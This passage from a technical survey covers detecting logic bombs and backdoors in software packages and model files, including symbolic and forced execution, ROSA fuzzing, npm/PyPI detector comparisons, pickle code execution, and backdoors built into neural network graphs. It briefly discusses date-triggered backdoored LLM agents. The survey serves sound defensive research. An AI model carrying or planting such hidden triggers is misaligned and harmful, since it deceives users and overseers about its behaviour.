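For *On Benchmarking the Capability of Symbolic Execution Tools with Logic Bombs*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2017) wrote 62 small programs, each with a harmless bomb behind a single kind of obstacle. They gave three open-source tools five minutes on each program: KLEE, which works from source code, and Triton and Angr, which work from compiled programs. A tool passed only if the input it generated set off the bomb.

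| What the condition involves | Programs | KLEE | Triton | Angr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values passed by indirect routes, such as a file | 9 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Buffer overflows | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Memory addresses that depend on the input | 8 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| Jumps to a calculated address | 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Floating-point numbers | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Integers that wrap round | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Library functions, such as sine | 8 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
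| Inputs that nobody declared as symbols | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Facts about the machine, such as whether a file exists | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Parallel threads | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Loops | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cryptographic functions | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 62 | 9 | 3 | 21 |

Angr solved 16 programs with a limit of one minute per program and 21 with a limit of five minutes. Raising the limit to 30 minutes did not change the results.

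The undeclared inputs matter most for package screening. One of these bombs goes off only under a particular process ID, the number that the operating system assigns to a running program. The tools treated only the program's argument as unknown, so they never tested a different ID. The NuGet guard would cause the same problem. A solver can easily handle its formula, but only if someone has declared the clock and the random number generator as inputs. MineSweeper reduces this problem by listing the input sources that the malware uses and letting the user choose which to treat as triggers.

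Later work has solved most of the benchmark. Bouras and Mechtaev (2026) used a 53-program version in *Defusing Logic Bombs in Symbolic Execution with LLM-Generated Ghost Code*. Their system, Gordian, keeps the solver but has a language model write helper code for the fragments that the solver cannot handle. In one example, a function computes *(x² + 6) mod 97*, the remainder after division by 97, and the target branch runs only if the result is 42 and *x* is above 20. The model writes a function that works backwards from 42 and finds two candidates for *x*, 6 and 91, of which only 91 is above 20.

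Three versions of KLEE set off between 17 and 21 of the 53 bombs. A tool that uses a language model instead of a solver set off 33 to 35. Gordian set off 45 to 50, depending on the language model. The language models tested are now at least a year old. Gordian runs every input on the original program, so bad helper code wastes time but cannot produce a false trigger. Only 45 of 100 sampled attempts to write an inverse function led to the target branch.

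These programs average 21 lines, and the original set has been public for years, so the models may have seen it in training. Gordian's results on four larger programs that parse structured text are a better guide to its use on real packages. It executed 56% of their lines at best, compared with 26% for KLEE, but a payload could still go unseen in the remaining 44%.

### Patching the function behind the guard

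Symbolic engines also work poorly on programs that start other processes or exchange data with them, as malware often does. *Malware MultiVerse* (Botacin and Grégio, 2021) therefore uses the engine only to find how to reach suspicious code. Its system, MalVerse, makes every function call return a symbol and explores the resulting paths. A classifier trained on harmless and malicious programs selects the paths that look suspicious. For each of these, MalVerse finds the return values that lead there and generates replacement functions that return them. The examiner can then run the malware with these replacements in an ordinary sandbox, an isolated machine for observing suspicious programs.

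In one MalVerse example, the program reads the processor clock, sleeps, reads the clock again, and runs its payload only if enough time has passed. This check detects sandboxes that skip the sleep to save time. MalVerse replaces the sleep and clock functions. The new sleep function returns at once, and the new clock function returns 0 on the first call and 11 on the second, so the program behaves as if it had waited. A similar patch might bypass the delay of 30 to 90 minutes in Sharp7Extend.

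MalVerse assumes that every decision in a program depends on a value that some function returned, though Botacin and Grégio acknowledge that this is not always true. They demonstrate the system on worked examples but do not report how often it succeeds on a larger collection.

### Taking both sides of the branch

When a solver cannot find an input that passes a guard, for example because the guard compares a cryptographic hash, Brumley and colleagues suggest that the engine could run the guarded code anyway. Forced execution extends this idea to every branch, without a solver. *JSForce* (2017) applied it to malicious JavaScript, and *DexLego* (2018) to Android apps. DexLego lists the branches that earlier runs did not take, then changes the outcomes of the conditions that control them during the next run. The app may crash on a path that it could never have taken by itself, so DexLego clears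 the error and continues.

*PyFEX* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate system for Python, built by modifying the standard interpreter. The interpreter translates a program into simple instructions, called bytecode, and executes them one by one. At a conditional jump, PyFEX copies the running process. The original follows the real outcome, and the copy takes the other branch. In a Python version of the NuGet guard, a copy would enter the branch for dates after 8 August 2027 and split again at the random-number test. One of the resulting processes would reach the line that kills the application, whatever the date or the random number, and nobody would have to declare the clock as an input.

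A forced process often lacks something it needs. VBucks, a program that steals personal data, looks for a login token for the chat service Discord, and an analyst's machine has none. Many attackers' servers are also gone by the time somebody examines the malware, and only 29 still responded in the packages that Wang and colleagues studied. When an operation fails because something is missing, PyFEX intercepts the error and supplies a synthetic object, a stand-in that accepts any operation and records its own history. If the program adds 1 to it, the result is a new stand-in labelled `ADD(Synthetic_Object, 1)`. The labels show that VBucks would have sent data derived from a Discord token to an outside server.

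Forcing both sides of every branch leads to path explosion too. One piece of malware checks three times whether it is on Windows, macOS or Linux, which gives 27 paths. PyFEX runs branches in separate processes only until they meet again, then merges them into one process that keeps the values from both, with real values taking priority over synthetic ones. Merging cut the average number of processes per package from 955 to 44. The 955 is an underestimate because it excludes 73 packages that would each have needed more than 100,000 processes.

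Finally, PyFEX calls every function that has not yet run, passing synthetic objects as arguments. This matters for libraries, because 19% of the malicious packages in the test set had code that runs only when another program calls a particular function. This step increased the number of executed statements by 47%, more than any other feature.

### How well PyFEX detects malicious packages

For the detection tests, a language model classified each package as malicious or benign from PyFEX's record of the run. Wang and colleagues began with 10,920 packages that earlier collections had labelled malicious. After removing 112 that turned out to be harmless and keeping one package from each group of near-identical ones, they had 2,961. They added an equal number of popular, benign packages. In the table, precision is the share of flagged packages that are malicious, recall is the share of malicious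 packages that the tool flags, and F1 combines the two.

| Tool | Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyFEX with a language model | Forced execution | 99.1% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Malguard | Static | 94.7% | 89.5% | 91.7% |
| EA4MP | Static | 91.3% | 86.0% | 88.6% |
| Package Analysis with GPT-5 | Static and dynamic | 93.6% | 83.8% | 88.4% |
| GuardDog | Static | 86.4% | 77.0% | 81.5% |
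| Bandit4Mal | Static | 83.8% | 71.8% | 77.4% |
| Package Analysis with GPT-5, dynamic results only | Dynamic | 50.0% | 45.2% | 47.4% |

The last row is the closest to ordinary testing, and it shows how much malicious behaviour a normal run can miss. But the table does not isolate the benefit of forcing branches. About 81% of the malicious packages had code that starts at installation or import, so many of them are not logic bombs, and the tools differ in several other ways. In packages with evasive checks, forcing branches exposed about 20 additional statements on average. Cleaning the data also helped PyFEX slightly, because Wang and colleagues found the 112 harmless packages by inspecting PyFEX's apparent errors, although the maintainers of the collections confirmed that the labels were wrong.

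A second set held 417 malicious programs written in Python and packed into stand-alone executables. Only PyFEX could analyse these, because it works on bytecode. The detector classified just eight of them as benign, all of which were empty or broken. The set contained no benign executables, so it cannot be used to measure a false-alarm rate.

The trial on new PyPI uploads is more informative for a registry. Over 90 days from August 2025, the detector flagged 222 of 50,427 packages, and Wang and colleagues confirmed that 212 were malicious. The ten false alarms amount to about 0.02% of all packages. At the average of 75 seconds per package, one machine would take about 44 days to scan them all. Nobody knows how many malicious packages the detector missed, but it did not flag some that PyPI's security team removed, including tools that test whether Instagram accounts exist.

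### A real trigger or a possible payload

A trigger input found by a solver is strong evidence, because anyone can run the original program on it and see the same result. It also shows when the payload will act, so users of the NuGet packages would know how long they have to remove them. But a solver may fail on a single loop or hash, leaving the payload behind it hidden.

Forced execution gets past the same loop or hash, but it can show behaviour that no real input produces. Suppose a backup program deletes the old copy only after verifying the new one. A forced run skips the verification and makes the program appear to destroy the user's only backup. Merging adds to the risk because a merged process can combine values from branches that exclude each other. Similarly, two of the ten false alarms in the PyPI trial occurred because PyFEX called otherwise inactive sample attack code in security-testing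 libraries.

An examiner could therefore use forced execution to find the branches that lead to harmful behavior, then run the solver only on those. If the solver finds an input, the examiner has a real trigger. If it proves that the path is impossible, the alarm was false. If it runs out of time, the result is inconclusive and a person has to read the code. Neither technique can reveal a payload that the attacker has encrypted with a key that is missing from the package. Wang and colleagues could still flag several such packages because the packages fetched data, decrypted it and ran the result.

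Forced execution has no direct equivalent for a neural model's weights, because they contain no branch instructions to override. A solver could in principle work without branch instructions, since a forward pass is arithmetic on an input, but the formula would have to cover the whole network.

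## Recognising a payload when it runs

An examiner who gets a payload to run will still record a pass if the test oracle doesn't detect the payload's effect. For example, an examiner could miss the factory commands that Sharp7Extend silently drops.

### Why crash-hunting misses a backdoor

Fuzzing is automated testing with huge numbers of partly random inputs. AFL++, one of the most widely used fuzzers, starts with a few example inputs, called seeds, and makes small random changes to them. It records which edges of the control-flow graph the program follows as it runs. When a changed input reaches code that earlier inputs did not, AFL++ saves it as a new seed and changes it further. This way, it can reach code deep in a program without solving any formulas.

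Coverage-guided fuzzing can find a hidden password. A nine-byte password has about 5 × 10²¹ possible values, far too many to try, but AFL++ can split the comparison into nine one-byte comparisons. Each correct byte then reaches a new edge in the program's control flow, so AFL++ keeps that input and works on the next byte. Trying every value of each byte would take 9 × 256 = 2,304 guesses.

After AFL++ finds the password, it checks whether the program crashed. A backdoor that works as intended logs the attacker in, and the program carries on without crashing. AFL++ therefore reports nothing and saves the password as one seed among hundreds or thousands.

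*Mutation Analysis* (2022) calls a crash an implicit oracle, a sign of trouble in any program. Sanitizers, which detect errors such as memory misuse, are also implicit oracles. A differential oracle compares the program's results with those of a second program written to the same specification. A metamorphic oracle needs only the program itself and a relation that should hold between its outputs for different inputs. For example, a tester who does not know the sine of 1.2 can still check that sin(1.2) equals sin(π − 1.2).

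### Similar inputs should have similar effects

Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues (2025), in *ROSA*, combine AFL++ with a metamorphic oracle for backdoors. They explain it with `sudo`, a Unix tool that runs a command as another user, usually a more powerful one, after checking a password. Suppose an attacker has added two lines:

```
function verify_user(password):
    result = check(password)
    if password == "let_me_in":       # trigger
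        result = SUCCESS              # payload
    return result
```

The oracle depends on input families, which are sets of inputs that the program's specification treats as similar. Inputs in the same family should therefore take similar paths through the code and have similar effects outside it. For a fixed user and command, `sudo` has two families, correct passwords and incorrect ones.

ROSA observes effects by recording system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start a process or send data. A payload must make these calls to do anything outside its own program. An incorrect password normally leads to the calls that print an error message. The string `let_me_in` is also an incorrect password, but it leads to the calls that start a new process as another user. ROSA reports it because it breaks the rule for its family of inputs.

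A real program has too many families to list by hand. The full version of `sudo`, for example, also takes different users, commands and option flags, in any combination. ROSA therefore approximates the families in two phases, grouping inputs by the paths they take through the program.

In phase 1, which lasts a minute in the main tests, AFL++ fuzzes the program and ROSA stores every input that covers a new combination of edges. These inputs represent normal behaviour. In phase 2 the fuzzing continues for hours, and ROSA compares each new input with the most similar stored one. If *E(x)* is the set of edges that input *x* covers and *S(x)* is the set of system call types it uses, ROSA picks the stored input *r* with the smallest distance

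*d(x, r)* = number of edges that only one of *x* and *r* covers,

and reports *x* if *S(x) ≠ S(r)*.

Suppose a new input covers edges 1, 2, 3 and 4 and uses the calls `read` and `open`. Stored input A covers edges 1 and 3, so its distance from the new input is 2. Stored input B covers only edge 2, so its distance is 3. ROSA compares the new input with A because A is closer. If A uses only `open`, ROSA reports the new input because of the extra `read`. When several stored inputs are equally close, ROSA reports the new one only if its calls differ from those of every one of them.

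If phase 1 is too short, the fuzzer misses some legitimate families and ROSA later flags them as backdoors, but if it is too long, the fuzzer may trigger the backdoor and store it as normal behaviour. Kokkonis and colleagues tried durations from 30 seconds to 20 minutes, and at the worst setting 72% of runs still found the backdoor. With the one-minute setting, a trigger got into the stored inputs in about 6% of runs but never prevented detection, because the backdoor still stood out when compared with other stored inputs.

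ROSA removes repeated reports, which cuts their number about tenfold, and a person judges the rest. The examiner runs each suspicious input and its stored partner under a tracing tool, looks only at the calls that differ, and decides whether they give somebody access they should not have. This takes about two minutes per input. In ProFTPD, a file server compromised in a real attack, the differing calls switched to the root account, which has full control of the machine, and opened a command shell. The input contained the command `HELP ACIDBITCHEZ`, which has no legitimate use in a file server.

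### Seventeen backdoors, eight hours each

No suitable test set existed, so Kokkonis and colleagues built one, called ROSARUM. It has 7 authentic backdoors, from router firmware and from attacks on open-source projects, and 10 synthetic ones. A researcher who had not worked on ROSA planted nine of the synthetic backdoors in programs from an existing fuzzing benchmark, and the tenth is the `sudo` example. Each backdoor got ten runs of eight hours on eight processor cores. The authentic ones gave these results:

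| Program | Trigger | Successful runs | Average time | Inputs to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linksys router | A particular network packet | 10 of 10 | 1.5 min | 1 |
| Tenda router | A particular network packet | 10 of 10 | 4 min | 2 |
| vsFTPd, a file server | A username containing ":)" | 10 of 10 | 6 min | 4 |
| D-Link router | A secret field in a web request | 10 of 10 | 15 min | 9 |
| PHP, a web language | A secret field in a web request | 9 of 10 | 2 h 4 min | 8 |
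| ProFTPD, a file server | A secret command | 6 of 10 | 3 h 38 min | 8 |
| Belkin router, with special seeds | A secret web address | 7 of 10 | 3 h 49 min | 5 |

ROSA found all 17 backdoors at least once, in an average of an hour and a half, and left an average of seven inputs for a person to check. But all ten runs on the Belkin backdoor failed with the standard seeds for web servers. ROSA found it only after Kokkonis and colleagues supplied seeds aimed at the part of the server that reads web addresses. That is a sensible place to look, but the new seeds also gave ROSA a hint about where the backdoor was.

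Counting both sets of Belkin runs, 156 of 180 runs succeeded. In the 24 failures, AFL++ never produced the trigger. The oracle recognised the backdoor every time AFL++ triggered it. For this benchmark, recognising the payload was therefore easier than reaching it, and a better way to generate inputs would improve the results without changing the oracle. The benchmark leaves out the 2024 backdoor in the compression tool xz, because only someone with the attacker's private key can trigger it.

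Of the four earlier backdoor detectors that Kokkonis and colleagues identified, only Stringer, from 2017, was still available and working. Stringer is a static tool that lists the fixed strings in a program that look like part of a trigger. It was nearly 2,000 times faster than ROSA but found only 4 of the 17 backdoors, and the smiley in vsFTPd was among the triggers it missed. It also gave the examiner an average of 308 strings to check, 44 times as many items as ROSA. Each string takes longer to check than a ROSA item, because the examiner has to find it in the compiled program and work out what it does. Stringer is a weak competitor, though, because it is a simple tool and eight years older than ROSA.

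### Payloads that make ordinary system calls

ROSA compares the types of system call a program makes and ignores what the program sends or writes with them. It would not distinguish the two branches of the navigation app used to explain TriggerScope, because they differ only in the route they request. To catch the long route, a tester would need an oracle with a rule about routes, for example that a journey should not get longer when only the date changes.

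The ROSARUM backdoors are also trapdoors in MITRE's sense, because someone has to supply the trigger. A fuzzer changes the input but usually not the clock, so it would not set off the NuGet database payloads before their trigger dates. A tester could extend the metamorphic idea to the clock by running the same query under two dates and checking that the system calls match. The tester would still have to pick a date after the trigger date and repeat the query often enough for the payload's random check to let it run.

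The date-triggered agents that Pallakonda and colleagues built would suit this test. An agent's commands are as easy to record as system calls, and for most requests they should not depend on the year. An examiner could give the agent each request twice, first with a 2025 date and then with a 2026 date, and look for a command that appears only in the 2026 run. A model that answers only in text issues no commands to compare, and two harmless answers to the same question can differ in almost every word, so the examiner needs a different signal for such models.

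### Watching a package install itself

Scanners at package registries observe each package for a much shorter time. OpenSSF, an industry foundation for open-source security, maintains a sandbox called package-analysis. The sandbox installs, imports and then executes each package inside nested containers, which isolate the package from the host machine. It uses the system calls to identify the commands the package ran, the files it opened and the internet addresses it contacted. *Pack-A-Mal* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes this sandbox and extends it with rules that search the resulting record for signs of malware, such as access to a file of private keys.

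The default running time is 10 seconds, far too short for the delayed payload in Sharp7Extend. The sandbox also normally runs Linux, so a payload meant only for Windows would not start. Vu and colleagues tested their version on a compromised cryptocurrency library, to which they added more code that steals files. The sandbox recorded the theft, but this package acts as soon as it can, so the test is little evidence of how well the sandbox detects packages that wait.

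*Towards Robust Detection of Open Source Software Supply Chain Poisoning Attacks* (Zheng, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes OSCAR, a system that exercises packages more thoroughly. OSCAR installs a package, imports all its modules, and calls the functions and class methods it finds in them. It infers each function's argument types from the source code and fills in random values. Like the similar step in PyFEX, this reaches payloads that a plain installation test cannot. OSCAR's F1 score was 0.95 on npm packages and 0.91 on PyPI packages. Over 18 months on the package mirrors of the Chinese financial company Ant Group, it identified 11,639 malicious packages.

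Zheng and colleagues justify this design by reasoning that attackers usually make their code easy to set off, because a complicated activation condition reduces the chance that an attack succeeds. This reasoning is convincing for an attacker who wants to steal passwords from as many developers as possible. It does not apply to one who wants a factory to fail in 2028 and needs the package to look harmless until then. Random function arguments would not satisfy a date check either, because the date does not come from an argument.

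Other systems learn the oracle from examples. In *eDySec*, Mehedi, Jurdak and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on records of system calls, network traffic and file access from 14,271 PyPI packages, half of them malicious. It classified 99% of the test packages correctly. But if a payload stays inactive throughout the recording, the record contains only ordinary behaviour, so no classifier can detect the payload from it. Mehedi and colleagues note that the most informative signals may appear only under specific conditions.

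### Eleven detectors on the same packages

*How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* provides the broadest comparison. It tests 11 tools, in 16 variants, on 6,420 malicious package versions and 7,288 benign packages, chosen from the most downloaded on npm. These are the results for the 15 variants that give a yes-or-no verdict:

| Tool | Basis of its verdict | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
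| IntelGuard | Language model with examples of known malware | 98.2% | 93.8% |
| GuardDog | Code patterns and data flows | 97.0% | 89.9% |
| SAP (XGBoost) | Machine learning on file statistics | 94.5% | 83.5% |
| ProfMal | Machine learning on graphs of behaviour | 97.6% | 77.5% |
| MalPacDetector (SVM) | Machine learning on 24 security features | 98.0% | 73.8% |
| MalPacDetector (naive Bayes) | Same features | 97.7% | 72.9% |
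| MalPacDetector (neural network) | Same features | 97.0% | 73.0% |
| SAP (random forest) | Machine learning on file statistics | 99.9% | 66.3% |
| SAP (decision tree) | Machine learning on file statistics | 99.9% | 65.6% |
| Cerebro | Machine learning on sequences of behaviour | 99.2% | 58.8% |
| Packj (sandbox) | Behaviour observed in a run | 56.8% | 95.5% |
| Packj (static) | Any use of sensitive functions | 50.4% | 98.7% |
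| OSSGadget | Text patterns in any file | 50.4% | 91.6% |
| GENIE | Strict data-flow queries | 99.8% | 46.1% |
| SocketAI | Language model with the code alone | 98.2% | 44.4% |

The remaining tool, EMPHunter, ranks installation scripts by how unusual they are. Given one malicious package among 111 benign ones, it ranked the malicious one in the top ten 80% of the time, provided that package had an installation script.

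The sandbox version of Packj has high recall because it flags most packages. It raised 4,656 false alarms, on 64% of the benign packages. Since 47% of the test set is malicious, flagging packages at random would give a precision of 47%, not far below Packj's 56.8%. In the test by Wang and colleagues, half the packages were malicious, and OpenSSF's sandbox had a precision of 50%, the same as random guessing. Running packages may still be useful, because a record of system calls shows what a package did. But the same call can start a build tool or open a connection for an attacker, and the oracle has to tell these apart.

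Comparing a package with known malicious code helps a language model recognise a payload. IntelGuard and SocketAI both use GPT-4.1 mini, a small language model from 2025. SocketAI asks the model to judge the code and then to challenge its own judgement, which often makes it abandon a correct one. IntelGuard first retrieves similar malicious code, from a collection based on more than 8,000 threat reports, for the model to compare with the package. IntelGuard's recall is 49 percentage points higher than SocketAI's, though better models may have narrowed this gap since. A trigger and payload unlike anything in the reports would also be harder for IntelGuard to detect.

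Detectors that learn from old malware can also go out of date. The SAP decision tree caught 87% of the malicious packages published in 2021 and only 39% of those from 2023. Attackers' code had become shorter and plainer rather than more sophisticated, so it looked more like the code in benign packages.

### How often malicious packages check a condition

In the npm collection, 80.3% of the malicious packages used no evasion technique, not even disguised text. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* explains that simple attacks worked because npm did not scan packages before publication. About 72% abused installation scripts. This may change, because *npm, PyPI, and Registry Changes You Should Actually Use in 2026* (Trent, 2026) reports that from version 12, released in July 2026, npm skips these scripts unless the developer approves them. Attackers who can't use installation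 scripts will have to put their code where it runs later, and a sandbox that only installs packages will run less of it.

Packages that check their environment before acting are the most similar to logic bombs. The detectors caught 39.5% of them on average, compared with 75% across the whole collection. The study's introduction gives 51.7% for the same figure, so the value is uncertain. Only 81 of the 6,420 packages contain such a check. None of the study's eight evasion categories is for packages that wait for a date.

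The data for Python are more detailed and support the same conclusion. *Unveiling Malicious Logic* took a random sample of 370 packages from a registry of known Python malware and labelled the statements that made each one malicious. It found 2,962 malicious indicators of 47 kinds, and 86% of the indicators were in `setup.py`, which runs at installation. Only 7% of the lines of code were malicious.

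The "conditional payload trigger" category accounts for 70 of the 2,962 indicators, or 2.4%. Despite its broad name, it covers only code that is restricted to certain operating systems. The published example checks for Windows and then decrypts and runs a hidden program. This check hides the payload from a Linux sandbox, but a large share of victims will meet the condition from the first day. The taxonomy has no separate category for triggers such as a date two years away or a secret phrase.

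Wang and colleagues report a much higher figure. Of their 2,961 malicious PyPI packages, 59% either checked their surroundings or hid their payload behind an unusual entry point, such as a function that runs only when an error occurs. The npm figure is lower partly because that collection, unlike theirs, still includes campaigns that published the same payload under many names, which gives simple attacks more weight. Wang and colleagues also use a broader definition. The most common checks were for traces of particular software, such as the messaging app Telegram (22% of packages), and for the operating system (16%). The 16% figure is consistent with the Python taxonomy, which lists 70 indicators of operating-system checks in 370 packages, so at most 19% of those packages had one.

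Malware uses most of these conditions to avoid analysts or find the right victims, and many ordinary machines meet them. Longer runs in more realistic sandboxes, with Windows and some common apps installed, would satisfy many of them, but not the NuGet date condition.

For this reason, the overall scores are a poor measure of how well a tool detects logic bombs. A detector that caught every other malicious package in the npm collection but missed all 81 with environment checks would have a recall of 98.7%. It would match the best tool in the table to within rounding and beat the rest. A buyer comparing overall scores would therefore choose a detector that had missed every package resembling a logic bomb.

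A more useful test would report conditional payloads separately and record why each miss occurred. Kokkonis and colleagues could do this because they had marked the backdoor in every test program, so they knew whether it had run. If a package detector classifies a package as benign even though the payload ran, its oracle needs work, but a better oracle would not help if the payload never ran.

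## The parts of a model package that are ordinary code

A downloaded model is usually a folder of files, some of which are ordinary software. How much an examiner can do with software methods depends on which part of the package they are examining.

| Part | What it contains | Do software methods apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Loading code | Python files that build the model and prepare its input | Yes, as they stand |
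| Serialised objects | Saved program objects, which some formats rebuild by executing instructions | Yes, with tools that can read the format |
| Computation graph | The operations and the connections between them | Partly, because an examiner can trace data through it but will rarely find an openly harmful act |
| Weights | Numbers | No |

Most models on Hugging Face, the largest public hub, need no code of their own because a standard library already implements their architecture. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found custom code in 36,697 of the hub's 2.1 million repositories, or 1.7%. To load one of these models, a user sets the `trust_remote_code` option. The publisher's Python files then run with the user's full privileges, much like an npm installation script.

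Siddiq and colleagues analysed these files as they would any other program. They traced function calls from the files that a loader imports and kept only the code that loading could reach. Across five hubs, this reduced 128,487 Python files to 67,009. They then ran standard static analysers, including Bandit, on the remaining code. Bandit reported a problem in 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, but 78% of its reports there concerned `assert` statements, which are rarely dangerous. Bandit is designed to find careless code, not triggers. PyFEX, which forces both sides of every branch in a Python program to run, would be a better choice for finding a date check.

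### Why loading a file can run code

Serialising an object converts it from a structure in a program's memory into bytes that can be stored in a file. Python's own format for this, pickle, stores a list of instructions for rebuilding the object, and a small interpreter inside Python executes them when a program loads the file. Some instructions create simple values such as numbers. Others import a Python function by name and call it, since a complex object may need a function to restore it. The format does not restrict which function is called, so a malicious file can name one that runs system commands. The payload can then run before the model processes any input.

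In *PickleBall*, Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) examined Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found pickle files in 44.9% of them. Repositories that offered only pickle files received more than 400 million downloads a month.

Most scanners of model files are static. They list the functions that a pickle file would import and compare them with a denylist of dangerous ones. They search for the payload regardless of the conditions under which it runs, so a trigger does not hide it from them. But an attacker can use a function missing from the denylist, or package the file in a way that the scanner cannot unpack.

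A restricted loader permits only the functions on an allowlist and refuses to load a file that needs any other. PyTorch, a machine-learning framework, has used one by default since version 2.6, but its single list omits functions that many legitimate models need. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that had only pickle files, and 15.4% contained a model that the loader would reject. Their own system, PickleBall, makes a separate list for each library by analysing the library's source code to identify the functions its models need.

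Other tools run the model in a sandbox and record its system calls. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) describes ModelShield, which links each system call to the loading or inference step that caused it. ModelShield then looks for harmful sequences, such as reading a private key and sending a similar amount of data to an outside address.

Kellas and colleagues assembled 84 malicious and 252 benign models to compare such tools, and Ali and Case later tested more tools on the same set:

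| Tool | Method | Malicious models caught (of 84) | Benign models flagged or blocked (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleBall | Allowlist for each library | 84 | 51 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | One allowlist | 84 | 95 |
| DynaHug | System calls during loading | 84 | 252 |
| ModelAudit | Static scan | 82 | 91 |
| PickleScan | Static scan | 79 | 16 |
| ModelScan | Static scan | 75 | 16 |
| ModelShield | System calls during loading and use | 47 | 0 |
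| ModelTracer | System calls during loading | 44 | 0 |
| Fickling | Static scan | 2 | 252 |

The restricted loaders caught every malicious model, but they also blocked between a fifth and two fifths of the harmless ones. They don't stop every attack, however. Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) report one in *ShadowPickle* that also gets past PyTorch's loader.

ModelShield's 37 misses overstate its weakness. In 23 cases the payload ran but did nothing harmful, and 16 of those only printed text. Another four payloads needed Windows, and five needed packages that the sandbox lacked. Ali and Case detected those five after installing the packages. Whether the tool should have flagged a file that only prints a message depends on what the user wants to know, since the same file could easily have carried a harmful command.

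### Malicious models on public hubs

Ali and Case also ran ModelShield on 145,000 models uploaded to three hubs between 25 March and 5 May 2026. It found 41 malicious ones, all among the 105,000 from Hugging Face. Of these 41, ModelScan detected 29%, PickleScan 56%, Fickling 80% and ModelAudit 93%. Fickling did much better than in the earlier test because more of the files were plain pickle files, which it can read.

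The comparison favours ModelShield because ModelShield found the 41. To look for models it had missed, Ali and Case ran all four static scanners on 10,000 of the models. The scanners flagged 565, and manual inspection confirmed eight as malicious. ModelShield had already found five of those eight. A reviewer relying on the static scanners would check about 70 alarms for every malicious model found.

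Ali and Case describe only two of the 41 as real-world malware. One gave its author remote control of the victim's machine, and users had downloaded it 108 times in the three days before its discovery. The other collected information about the machine and sent it out. Many of the rest may be tests or demonstrations. In 19 of the 41, the payload acted only when the model was in use, so a sandbox test that stopped after the model loaded would have missed it.

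These numbers are much lower than some scanners' own counts. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) cites a report that the company Protect AI found "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models in a scan of 1.41 million repositories. That is nearly 4%, compared with 0.04% in the Hugging Face part of the ModelShield scan. The two scans cover different periods, but most of the gap probably comes from Protect AI counting files with suspicious features, while ModelShield counts harmful acts.

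Neither figure is a count of logic bombs. ModelShield gives the model a made-up input and monitors it for a median of 12 seconds, and Ali and Case acknowledge that a payload that depends on a timer or a particular input may not run. A static scanner might still catch such a payload because it ignores the conditions that trigger it.

### Formats that hold only numbers

Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face released in 2022, removes the problem by storing only weights and the information needed to arrange them. The file has no instruction for calling a function, so there is no payload for a scanner to find. But the loader still needs code for the architecture. As Digregorio and colleagues point out, a user who gets that code from an untrusted source faces the same risk.

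Converting a model to safetensors can leave the old file in place. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) reports that 98.7% of repositories kept their PyTorch files after using Hugging Face's conversion tool. A program that loads the older file does not get the protection safetensors provides.

Some model files can run code when loaded even though their format looks like plain data. Keras and Skops, two tools for saving and loading models, describe a model's structure in JSON, a text format that cannot execute anything, but their loaders turn names in the text into Python objects and functions. Digregorio and colleagues found six vulnerabilities in the two tools, each of which let a model file run arbitrary code. The developers have since fixed them. When the team uploaded its test exploits to Hugging Face, the site labeled two of them "Safe"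 because none of its scanners supported the Skops format, though a user could reasonably have taken the label to mean that a scanner had examined the file.

Names like Keras's "safe mode" may also make users less careful. In a small survey by the same team, 44 of 53 practitioners worried about code execution when safe mode was off, and only 8 when it was on.

### Backdoors in the computation graph

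A model file that cannot run system commands can still contain a backdoor in its computation graph. Frameworks can export this graph in ONNX, an open format that records each operation and where its inputs come from. Unlike a control-flow graph, a computation graph has edges that carry data, and most of its operations run on every input.

Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, put a backdoor in the graph of an image classifier by adding a connection from the input image to a late layer. Fixed operations on that connection detect a small pattern. In simplified form, the layer's normal output *h* becomes

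*h′ = h + D(x)*,

where *x* is the image and *D* is the detector. For ordinary images *D(x)* is close to zero and the network works normally. When the pattern is present, *D(x)* is large enough to drown out *h*. The condition is therefore in the arithmetic, and the graph needs no `if`.

On a standard set of small images in ten classes, the model's accuracy was 80.2% without the trigger and 10.0% with it, no better than guessing. Bober-Irizar and colleagues then discarded the weights of such a model and trained the same architecture from scratch to recognise 12 celebrities. Retraining removed two backdoors stored in weights but not the one in the graph. In the published examples, the network with the graph backdoor identified every face with the trigger as Will Smith.

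Retraining cannot remove *D* because *D* contains no weights to adjust. The rest of the network could learn to cancel its effect, but only if *D* became active during training. To survive retraining, a backdoor of this kind therefore has to stay inactive on ordinary data and have a path from input to output with no trainable weights. Bober-Irizar and colleagues suggest rejecting any architecture with such a path. An examiner can find possible backdoor paths by following the edges of the graph, but would still have to judge what each one is for, since many standard networks also have shortcuts around layers. Architectures designed by automated search are even harder to inspect because their normal structure is irregular.

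### Tracing data through the graph

In *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (2025), Küchler, Petrov and colleagues applied taint analysis to graphs. Servers often save time by processing several users' requests together in a batch. One user's request should never affect another's answer, but the team built graph backdoors that copy data between users when a trigger appears.

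Their checker gives each user a number and attaches a pair of labels to every value in the graph, the lowest and the highest number of any user who could have influenced it. When an operation combines two values, the labels combine as

*(a, b) ⋆ (c, d) = (min(a, c), max(b, d))*.

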